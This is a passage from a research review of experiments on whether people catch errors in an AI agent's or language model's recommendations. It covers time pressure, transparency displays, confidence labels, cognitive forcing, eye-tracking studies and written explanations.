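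The first convoy experiment fits this explanation. A short reason helped participants catch more errors despite their other tasks, but the simulation paused while they decided, so checking took no time away from those tasks. The benefit might have been smaller if the convoy had kept moving, as a real one would.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that people with more attention control, the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore the rest, gained from the fuller display. The paper suggests that this could matter for selecting and training operators. The finding may also help explain the 2023 result, if extra work uses up the attention people need to read the graphs properly.

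### Time pressure when the aid gives no reasons

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, of the Technical University of Berlin, studied time pressure with aids that only give advice. Their experiments help show what hurried operators do with a recommendation given without reasoning, but did not test transparency.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) asked people to inspect X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. Earlier research had suggested that hurried people rely more on an aid, which could improve results when the aid is better than they are. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

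When the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, time pressure hurt both those with an aid and those without one. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure hurt only those working alone. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. The vehicle task usually shows the map, the recommendation and the reasoning at once, so participants can read the agent's answer before forming their own. Nobody has shown that delaying the recommendation would help them, and the 12-second limit leaves little time for a delay.

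In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had participants search for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Participants had to move the mouse over parts of the image to inspect them, so the researchers could measure how much of it each person had looked at. People inspected less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. Time pressure reduced accuracy among unaided participants, but not measurably among those with the aid.

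Stable accuracy under time pressure doesn't mean that hurried participants were still catching the aid's errors. Someone who searches less and follows the aid more will be about as accurate as the aid, whatever the deadline. Rieger and Manzey interpret the reduced searching as a sign that participants followed the aid without checking it thoroughly.

Participants did not accept all of the aid's advice, though. If they had, they would have matched the aid's sensitivity, but the person and the aid together were always less sensitive than the aid alone. Participants must have overruled good advice too often for the errors they caught to make up for it.

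Transparency might help with this kind of mistake, since it led people in the vehicle experiments to reject fewer good plans. To test this, researchers would need to add reasons to an aid like Rieger and Manzey's and record how much people search.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) have already used this method with more realistic images. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants inspected luggage by uncovering the image with the mouse. Tatasciore and colleagues recommend eye-tracking or similar "unmasking" techniques for future vehicle experiments, to find out how people learn to use the graphs. Recordings from these techniques would also show whether a participant looked at the storm on the map before accepting a plan that didn't account for it.

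### Display format when seconds count

Showing more information doesn't necessarily slow people down. People decided faster with high transparency in the pooled vehicle experiments. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also describes studies where transparency helped people start evasive manoeuvres for drones sooner and judge plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission more quickly.

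The vehicle graphs are easy to scan because everything has a fixed place, with Plan A always on the left. An operator who knows the layout can go straight to the graph for the most important capability and ignore the others.

Operators need practice to learn a display's layout. In the second of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, high transparency made no difference to decision times in the first block of 50 missions, but by the third block, participants with the high-transparency display were faster than those with the low-transparency one. In the first experiment, where participants switched between displays from mission to mission, decisions were no faster with high transparency. A new operator with 12 seconds to decide may therefore get no benefit from a graph that would help an experienced one.

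Chan's participants took longer to reject wrong recommendations when the display explained the agent's reasoning in text. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people responded much more slowly when shown the most persuasive text that a language model wrote, although response times varied widely between people. But RoboLeader's reasons, which were only a few words long, did not noticeably lengthen decisions in the first convoy experiment. How much the operator has to read, and how far they have to look for something to compare it with, probably matter more than whether the display uses words or pictures. None of these studies showed the same reasoning in both formats under the same deadline, so this is an inference from very different tasks.

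Another option is to let operators ask for the reasoning. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier vehicle experiment in which some people requested information as they needed it and others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose were faster and about equally accurate. Making hurried operators go through every step may slow them down without helping them catch more errors.

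### Does a faster decision mean less checking?

Average times to a correct decision can't show whether high transparency helped students reject bad plans faster, partly because they mostly reflect acceptances of good plans. The rates in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* imply that these acceptances made up nearly four in five correct decisions with high transparency. Students were one second faster on average with that display, but this could be entirely because they accepted good plans about 1.3 seconds faster, with no change in how long they took to reject bad ones.

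For 67 of the students in the same experiment, a label beside each recommendation described the agent as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned that these meant 60% and 90% confident, and the agent was right that often. The table shows how results changed when the label went from "somewhat" to "highly" confident, and when the display went from low to high transparency for all 131 students.

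| | "Highly confident" label | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct decision | 1.7 seconds faster | 1.0 second faster |
| Hit rate | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Correct rejection rate | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.07 | +0.34 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.30 | −0.14 |

The label made students quicker and more agreeable, and they caught fewer errors. The small change in sensitivity was not significant. This is what less checking should look like, and it was a reasonable response to advice that was right more often. (Part of the time saving may be an artefact, because missions with the "highly confident" label gave students fewer bad plans to reject, and rejections may take longer.)

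High transparency also saved time, but students became better at telling good plans from bad and caught as many errors as before. Simply deferring to the agent would not produce that result. The graphs seem to have helped students confirm good plans faster without making bad ones easier to notice. The averages can't show whether some students checked less while others checked more effectively.

When participants had competing tasks, those shown the agent's reasoning decided faster and agreed with it more often, but were no more accurate. A plausible explanation is that they checked the advice less. Loft and colleagues found direct evidence of less checking in another vehicle experiment, where people with a more transparent display verified the advice less often.

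The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues points the other way. Participants saw different amounts of information about the vehicles, with or without a recommendation, and decided faster when they saw more. If this was also true without a recommendation, accepting the agent's answer can't explain all the time saved. But participants could still have relied on the agent's figures without checking them.

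Slower decisions aren't necessarily more careful. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to defer more to incorrect advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations made people rely more on the model, and much of the increase was on incorrect predictions.

### Recent experiments with time limits

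Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary both the time limit and the explanation, so Tatasciore and Loft's experiment remains the most direct test. Recent studies more often vary time pressure while giving advice without explanations, or study explanations without a tight deadline.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 people doing a pathology task moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant increase (p = .017). The average combines good and bad advice, so it doesn't show how many more of the AI's errors people accepted under time pressure.

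Salatino and colleagues' own experiment is closer to military use. Thirty-six cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without advice from an AI. The AI gave its advice after they had reviewed the scenario and did not explain it. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions. They report only that the type of scenario affected how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible under time pressure (an average rating of 71 compared with 73, on a scale from −100 to 100) and less responsible with the AI's advice (69 compared with 75).

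Salatino and colleagues take the drop under time pressure as evidence that pressure may lead to overreliance. But people can feel less responsible for a decision without accepting more bad advice, and the paper does not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared two kinds of decision support in medical emergencies, one that only gives information and one that also makes recommendations. The comparison could be useful to military designers, because a hurried operator has no recommendation to accept when a display gives only information. To isolate the effect of time pressure, an experiment would also have to give some participants more time and include enough wrong recommendations to measure how many they catch.

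## Evidence on whether operators check the reasoning, and attempts to make them check

A few experiments directly recorded whether operators checked the reasoning, instead of inferring this from decision times. Others tried to encourage checking by changing the display or the instructions.

### Paying to verify the advice

In the vehicle-selection experiment by Loft and colleagues, participants could pay to verify the agent's advice with a calculator. A wrong choice cost more on high-risk missions. One group had a more transparent display than the other.

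On high-risk missions, participants used the calculator more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. Both results fit the earlier inequality, in which a larger loss from a missed error (m) makes checking worth the effort. Participants also reported a heavier workload on these missions.

Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. High stakes slowed decisions only with the less transparent display.

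Loft and colleagues count the drop in checking as a benefit because participants were just as accurate with fewer checks. On this reading, the display gave participants the same help as the calculator for less effort. Someone who can see how the agent reached its answer may be able to compare that reasoning with the map and skip the arithmetic.

The other possibility is that the display lulled people into reading the agent's account instead of making a calculation that didn't depend on it.

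The unchanged accuracy weakly favours the first reading, because participants who had simply stopped checking should have caught fewer errors. However, a small rise in hits could have hidden a larger fall in correct rejections. Later vehicle experiments found more hits without a clear loss of correct rejections, which suggests that a good display can replace some checking. But in Bhaskara and colleagues' experiment from the same year, people caught fewer errors with the more transparent display, so such displays could realistically also lull people into checking less.

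Comparing calculator use on right and wrong recommendations would help separate the two readings. If people with the transparent display skipped the calculator mainly when the advice was right, the display was helping them decide what to check. If they skipped it as often when the advice was wrong, they were saving money but catching fewer errors as a result.

Tatasciore and colleagues used the same payment method in the first of their 2025 experiments but did not replicate the effect of stakes. Participants caught no more errors on high-risk missions than on low-risk ones. That experiment had no calculator, so a worried participant could only look more carefully at the same screen, for up to 24 seconds. Higher stakes may help only when cautious operators have a way to improve their answers, but this is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways.

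### Removing the recommendation

Some researchers think the recommendation itself discourages checking. In *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that decision aids should give people evidence for and against the options they are considering, instead of recommending one option and defending it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, similarly favours automation that helps people understand a situation over automation that tells them what to do in *From here to autonomy* (2017).

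Gegoff and colleagues tested part of this idea in a 2025 experiment with 142 students, who each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw only the map, the alerts and the weights. Another also saw the system's final figures for each vehicle, and a third saw the calculations behind those figures. The system recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5% of missions. After choosing a vehicle, students in the two groups with extra information had three seconds to say whether that information was accurate.

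| | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Judged the information's accuracy correctly | 93% | 94% |
| Time to a correct decision | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |

Gegoff and colleagues interpret the better judgements of accuracy to mean that students scrutinised the information more when they had no recommendation. The workload ratings are consistent with this. Without recommendations, students who saw the extra information reported a heavier workload than those who did not, but the difference was not significant when students had recommendations.

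However, the gain in scrutiny was only one percentage point, or less than one mission in 60, and the evidence for it is modest (p = .04). The loss in vehicle choices was about two or three missions in 60, with much stronger evidence (p < .001). A commander choosing between these two systems on overall results would keep the recommendations.

The observed 89% accuracy does not show whether recommendations cause people to miss errors. It could come from a hit rate of 95% and a correct rejection rate of 61%, or from rates of 92% and 75%, so the gain may have come entirely from missions where the advice was right.

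A more useful comparison would look at how often students chose the right vehicle with and without advice on only the missions where the advice was wrong. The experiment's design allows this because the researchers varied which set of missions came with recommendations. If students did better without the advice, then it misled them, whereas equally poor results would mean that the missions were simply hard.

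The experiment is also an incomplete test of Miller's proposal. It removed the recommendation but left the system's errors in the graphs. On a mission where fuel carries 80% of the weight, students can effectively tell which vehicle the system favors from the shorter fuel bar, even without a recommendation. Miller's design would respond to the option a person had in mind and present the evidence for and against it.

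Gegoff and colleagues also found that the extra information improved students' vehicle choices by roughly 5 percentage points when they had recommendations, but not when they chose alone. They conclude that the information was useful only alongside a recommendation. This conclusion is too strong, because the two effects did not differ significantly (p = .28).

Students made correct decisions fastest when they had no extra information, taking 14.2 seconds on average. They took 19.9 seconds when shown only the final figures and 15.7 seconds when also shown the sums behind them.

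### Letting operators ask for the reasoning

Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to study the agent's reasoning more closely if they had chosen to see it. Both of their 2025 experiments included a block of 50 missions in which participants could choose the low- or high-transparency display for each mission. In the first experiment, they chose after a six-second preview of the mission, before the recommendation appeared. In the second, they started with the low-transparency display and could click to see the high-transparency one at any point.

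| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Participants who always chose it | 5% | 14% |

The fuller display appeared immediately and added little clutter. The researchers had considered delaying it, but decided against this because people in a pilot study were already reluctant to ask for the reasoning. In the earlier vehicle experiment, participants who could request information did so on 68% of missions, so the reluctance depends partly on the design.

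Participants did not catch more errors when they had the choice than with either fixed display, and their sensitivity did not improve. With the choice, they accepted more good plans than with the low-transparency display and about as many as with the high-transparency one. In the first experiment, they also reported a heavier workload when they had to choose.

People mostly asked for the reasoning when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they had rated the missions on which they chose the fuller display at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. They chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

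Operators can sensibly use a mission's difficulty to judge when they need help, but it is a poor guide to when the agent is wrong. A mission with one dominant weight looks easy, yet the agent may have left out the hazard that decides it. An operator who asks for the reasoning only on missions that look hard will not see that the hazard's symbol is missing. In the second experiment, participants could ask for the reasoning after seeing a recommendation that surprised them, but having this option did not raise the correct rejection rate either.

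It is unclear whether the reasoning helped on the missions where people opened it. Tatasciore and colleagues did not draw conclusions from comparing those missions with the rest, because people opened the reasoning on harder missions, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway. Researchers could randomly grant only some requests to see the reasoning, then compare mistakes on granted and refused requests to measure how much it helped people who wanted it.

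Tatasciore and colleagues expect people to ask for reasoning more often when an agent is less reliable, as the inequality implies. The inequality also implies that operators of a very reliable agent would rarely ask, so in the field they might hardly use a display that stays hidden until they request it.

### Labels showing the agent's confidence

If operators can't check everything, the agent could flag the recommendations that most need checking. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used the labels "somewhat confident" (60%) and "highly confident" (90%) for this purpose. The table shows how many wrong plans operators failed to catch with each label per 100 missions, averaged over both displays.

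| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 5 |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Wrong plans accepted | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |

Students clearly used the labels but did not accept fewer wrong plans overall. They accepted 7.0 per 100 missions, compared with about 6.8 for the 64 students without labels.

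Students who saw no labels caught 73% of the errors. Students who saw labels did only slightly better than that on errors labeled "somewhat confident" and 9 percentage points worse on errors labeled "highly confident". Few errors were labeled "highly confident", so the overall rate hardly changed. The two groups contained different students, so small differences between them mean little, but there is no sign that the "somewhat confident" label made people much better at catching errors.

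The researchers had hoped that low confidence would send students to the graphs, which should have made high transparency especially useful on those missions. With high transparency, correct rejections rose from 74% to 75% when the agent was somewhat confident and from 62% to 67% when it was highly confident, but the two increases did not differ reliably. Low confidence apparently made students less willing to agree with the agent without making them use the graphs more effectively.

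A label of 60% confidence also gives the operator a reason to check the advice but no help in checking it. Without other information, the operator should still accept the advice, because it is right more often than not. Rejecting it outright makes sense only if it is usually wrong, as low-confidence advice was in McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots.

Changing the label's format may not be enough. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes work by Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained mostly blue or orange dots. Neither percentages nor likelihood ratios, such as 39 to 1, helped them use an aid more accurately.

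Graded alarms did help in experiments by Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey, in which participants had another task at the same time. The vehicle researchers suggest that confidence information may matter more to busy people. This is plausible, because an operator with time for only ten checks benefits more from knowing what to check than one who can check everything. Nobody has tested the vehicle labels with competing tasks.

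A confidence label is also unreliable when the agent can't detect that it is missing information. Because RoboLeader had not received command's message reopening a road, it might have reported high confidence that the road was blocked. The label would then discourage the operator from checking a recommendation they had the information to reject.

### Telling people to check more carefully

A more direct approach is to tell operators when they are trusting the agent too much or too little. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, when participants in one group trusted the agent inappropriately, they received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. Another group received no such feedback. All participants used both a low- and a high-transparency display.

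The feedback neither made participants' use of the advice more accurate nor increased the benefit of transparency. Participants may have ignored the instruction because checking still took more effort than it seemed worth. They may have followed it without knowing what to look for, since they were told to "check carefully" but not which symbol was missing from which bar. Or they may already have been checking as well as they could.

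Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If people ignored the instructions, a reward for catching errors might help. If they didn't know where to look, they would gain more from training on the agent's typical mistakes, or from a display that highlights route hazards the agent has not taken into account. If they were already doing their best, only an easier task or more time would help. The accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, but records of where people look might.

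### What eye-tracking shows about rejecting bad advice

There is still no eye-tracking evidence on the vehicle graphs, but two papers on one hospital experiment address a closely related question. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI's recommended doses, along with four kinds of explanation, and could revise the original choice.

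The researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves. Two of the six recommendations each doctor received were unsafe, with doses far too high or far too low. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Asking for help is reasonable when advice is doubtful, but it would be less useful to a vehicle operator with 25 seconds and nobody to ask.

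Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not then look more at the patient's chart or monitor. Festor and colleagues infer that the doctors did not return to the evidence to find out why the advice might be wrong.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found no clear evidence that doctors looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. A doctor's gaze settled on an explanation an average of 75 times with safe advice and 94 times with unsafe advice. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a difference reliably, so doctors may have consulted the explanations somewhat more with unsafe advice.

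Nagendran and colleagues also found no strong relationship between how often a doctor's gaze settled on each area and how far the doctor moved from the original dose towards the AI's dose, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The study had 19 doctors, who each saw two unsafe recommendations, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. Moving towards a dose is also not quite the same as accepting it.

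The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it, as measured by gaze data. Designers therefore should not rely on self-reports to measure whether operators check the agent's reasoning.

Doctors could catch so many errors without going back to the chart because they had already examined the patient and settled on a dose, and the unsafe doses were extreme. They could compare the advice with their own answer from memory. This is still verification, but they did most of the work before the advice appeared, so a record of where they looked afterwards would not show it.

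Operators in the vehicle task usually have no answer of their own to compare with the recommendation. Making them decide before they see the advice, one of a set of techniques called "cognitive forcing", could give them one. The hospital experiment is some evidence that this could help with gross errors, but it did not include a group that saw the advice first. It is weaker evidence for errors like a missing 10-point fuel penalty, which may not look extreme to anyone.

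### Failing to look and failing to notice

An operator can miss an error by not checking the recommendation, or by checking it without noticing what is wrong. If L is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator checks, and N is the share of those checks that reveal the error, then, ignoring lucky guesses and assuming that the operator acts on what they find,

correct rejection rate = L × d.

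The following figures are invented.

| Illustrative case | Share checked (L) | Errors found when checking (d) | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 0.88 | 0.80 | 70% |
| Transparent display | 0.78 | 0.90 | 70% |

The transparent display makes each check more effective but also leads the operator to check less often, and the two changes cancel out. This would explain the reduced verification in Loft and colleagues' experiment and the unchanged correct rejection rate in the later vehicle studies, although nobody has separately measured how often operators check and how effective each check is in any of these studies.

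There is good evidence that people sometimes fail to look. Rieger and Manzey's participants inspected less of an image when they had an aid, and participants who could choose whether to open the agent's reasoning left it closed on more than half of their missions. But leaving it closed doesn't prove that they skipped the check, because they could still have checked the recommendation against the map, which stayed on the screen.

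Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 data suggest that people can notice most errors when the task requires them to look. The information was inaccurate on about a third of missions, and students who received recommendations judged its accuracy correctly 93% of the time. Even if all their mistakes were on those missions, they identified at least three-quarters of the inaccuracies. Asking about accuracy after every mission probably kept them checking. An operator who only has to accept or reject a plan might check less often and miss more errors.

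A student could notice a wrong number, mistake it for one of the harmless errors and still accept a bad plan. The formula above leaves out this last step, which is working out what an error means for the decision. An operator who gets this step wrong needs help with it, and a brighter hazard symbol would not provide that help.

People can check an aid's advice and still accept it when it is wrong. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people used an aid that was right 87% of the time and agreed with 71% of its wrong judgements. An explanation raised their trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they agreed when the aid was wrong. The paper argues that they were not always agreeing blindly, since they agreed less often with the aid's wrong judgements than with its judgements overall. Some may have examined the evidence themselves and reached the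 same wrong conclusion. Testing unaided people on the same cases would show how much of the 71% was due to the aid.

People may also sense a problem without being able to identify it. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* proposes using visual attention to detect such suspicion, which a questionnaire might miss. The doctors' longer looks at unsafe advice could be an example. In a system that supports several operators, this signal might usefully trigger a second opinion, even if the person looking has not decided to reject the advice.

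Gaze is a limited measure of checking. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats frequent looks at an automated system as a sign of monitoring and lower trust, but cautions that they are informative only when trust is relevant to what the person is doing. An operator may stare at a graph because it is confusing or the brightest thing on the screen. Looking at the agent's graph also doesn't show that the operator compared it with other evidence.

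*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* examines whether people reading chest X-rays with an AI's help return to the image when the AI's output deserves scrutiny. According to its title, explanations that readers can verify support this kind of checking. More looks at the X-ray would not by themselves mean that readers caught more of the AI's errors, so studies need to measure both.

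The vehicle task suits such an experiment, which could use the unmasking method described earlier. If most people who accepted a plan that ignored a storm had never uncovered the storm on the map, designers should put the map's hazards and the agent's calculation in the same place. If most had uncovered both the storm and the empty space above the bar, they had already seen the relevant information, and training them to compare the two would help more than adding more reasoning to the display.

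## Experiments with explanations from machine-learning and language models

Like the vehicle operator, people who ask a language model to help with a diagnosis or check a news claim receive a recommendation with reasons and have to notice when it is wrong. Many of these civilian experiments also include explanations written by a model that made a real mistake, which the military experiments lack.

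### The dispute before language models

Early experiments mostly used classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and explained a result by highlighting the words or features that most influenced it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

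The explanations did not improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence rating alone and 88% when an explanation of the AI's answer was added. But on both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations simply made people agree with the AI more often.

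The LSAT explanations were well suited to persuading people. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations, so one of them wrote an argument for each answer choice, right or wrong, in the style of a test-preparation book. The book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved results by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing such clear errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

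*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which tries to make people think before they accept advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

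| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing closed a little under half of the gap between people who saw the wrong suggestion immediately and people who had no AI. But it did not improve results overall. People chose the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67%. Every group that had the AI also saw its explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations did any harm.

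Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that explanations had often failed because using them took as much effort as doing the task. They asked people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

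Among 340 participants, the highlighted route reduced wrong acceptances in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in the smaller ones, where people could more easily find the exit themselves. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, since following it on the maze is slow. The amount of effort an explanation saves may also help explain the results of the vehicle experiments. An operator can work out a vehicle's score with a single addition, so the graphs save much less effort than a highlighted route through a large maze.

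In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong exit. A display can help a lot when it makes the error obvious, but if an agent could detect its own illegal move, an operator would not have to catch it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extended the argument to explanations in general, claiming that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. For example, highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but not whether the review is positive. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source, however, can settle a factual question.

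Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, the only five in which it clearly helped a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. They classified the explanations when the results were already known, which makes this pattern less convincing. Outperforming both the person and the AI is also a different goal from catching more errors.

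### Written reasons and wrong answers

Language models usually give reasons in fluent prose without being asked. Four recent experiments compared language-model answers, or similar AI advice, with and without written reasons.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 American adults a fictional model's answers to yes-or-no factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The model was called Theta. *AI Knows Best?* (Eason Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked experienced tutors and people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was appropriate. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked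 high school graduates to judge a model's answers to engineering entrance-exam problems that most of them could not solve.

The AI was right 80% of the time in the tutoring task and half the time in the other three.

| | Right answers accepted, no reasons | Right answers accepted, reasons | Wrong answers accepted, no reasons | Wrong answers accepted, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
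| *AI Knows Best?*, tutors | 79.4% | 84.4% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| *AI Knows Best?*, online participants | 86.6% | 88.5% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Palod and colleagues, model's full reasoning | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Palod and colleagues, explanation written afterwards | 60.4% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

(The tutoring figures come from how often people were wrong when the AI was wrong, and right when it was right.)

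When shown reasons, people accepted more right answers in every row and more wrong answers in every row but one. None of these explanations noticeably raised the correct rejection rate. The vehicle experiments found a similar gain in hits, but the correct rejection rate stayed level there, whereas here it seems to have fallen slightly in most rows.

In Kim and colleagues' first comparison, wrong acceptances rose by 4.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The rise was larger, from 68.2% to 76.9%, when they added an explanation to an answer that already had links to sources. Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on whether people used the AI's verdict. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which tested a language model's analysis of another AI's predictions about income and reoffending, also found no significant difference in wrong acceptances.

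Palod and colleagues tested only 25 people in each condition, and each person judged four wrong answers. Their abstract reports that showing a model's full reasoning increased acceptance of its answers "regardless of their correctness", but their figures show an increase only for right answers. The results for explanations written after the answer fit the claim better, although a difference of about four points is small for a sample this size.

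The tutoring experiment gives firmer evidence, because written reasoning had a significant effect on both right and wrong answers (p = .004 for each). With reasoning, the tutors' overall accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.6% because most of the AI's labels were right, but the share of its errors that they missed also rose, from 66% to 75%.

The tutors also spent longer on each decision, about 10 seconds instead of six. They presumably spent much of that time reading the reasoning, but it did not help them find the mistakes. Many of these errors were hard to spot anyway, since tutors working without any AI were wrong on 52% of the same items. The AI's label raised that figure by 14 percentage points, and adding the reasoning raised it by another nine.

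*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice based on several kinds of data and found a similar shift. Its figures imply that the hit rate rose from 68% with the first to 77% with the last, and the misuse rate from 56% to 64%. The paper concludes that the displays changed how often people agreed with the AI, but that their ability to tell good advice from bad stayed about the same. Because the AI was right three times out of four, agreeing with it more often was enough to make people more accurate.

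### Putting evidence within reach

Links to sources had a better effect than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources a language model cites.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. Those who did accepted about 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when participants had links but left them closed. The links may not account for the whole difference, because those who clicked may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

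Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. Only three of their 208 participants opened none of the documents. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

As in Loft and colleagues' calculator experiment, people who saw reasons checked less, but their accuracy was not clearly worse. A good summary could save people from reading a second document, and some participants reported noticing errors in the AI's logic when they compared its explanation with the evidence. But the data are also compatible with explanations raising wrong acceptances by about 10 points.

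Rejecting a verdict was unusually easy in this experiment, because participants only had to choose "do more research" and didn't have to find a better answer. That probably helps explain why wrong acceptances were so much less common than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The researchers had also redesigned the task after people in early trials read the evidence and ignored the AI.

Sometimes an explanation contains evidence against its own answer. In one of Kim and colleagues' questions, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictions like this one, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained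 contradictions, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the questions may also have differed in difficulty.

The 69.7% figure is more worrying for a designer. Participants could see both populations, had no map to consult and no deadline, and most still accepted the answer. An operator who has to notice a missing hazard symbol faces a harder version of the same task.

An explanation can also include the case against the recommendation. Palod and colleagues showed one group arguments both for and against the model's answer. That group accepted 46.9% of wrong answers and 67.7% of right ones, compared with 54.2% and 60.4% for people who saw only the answer. Both changes are improvements, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, they could be due to chance. In a similar earlier experiment, Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's second choice when its confidence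 was low. People then agreed with the AI less, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

### What doctors do with a model's reasons

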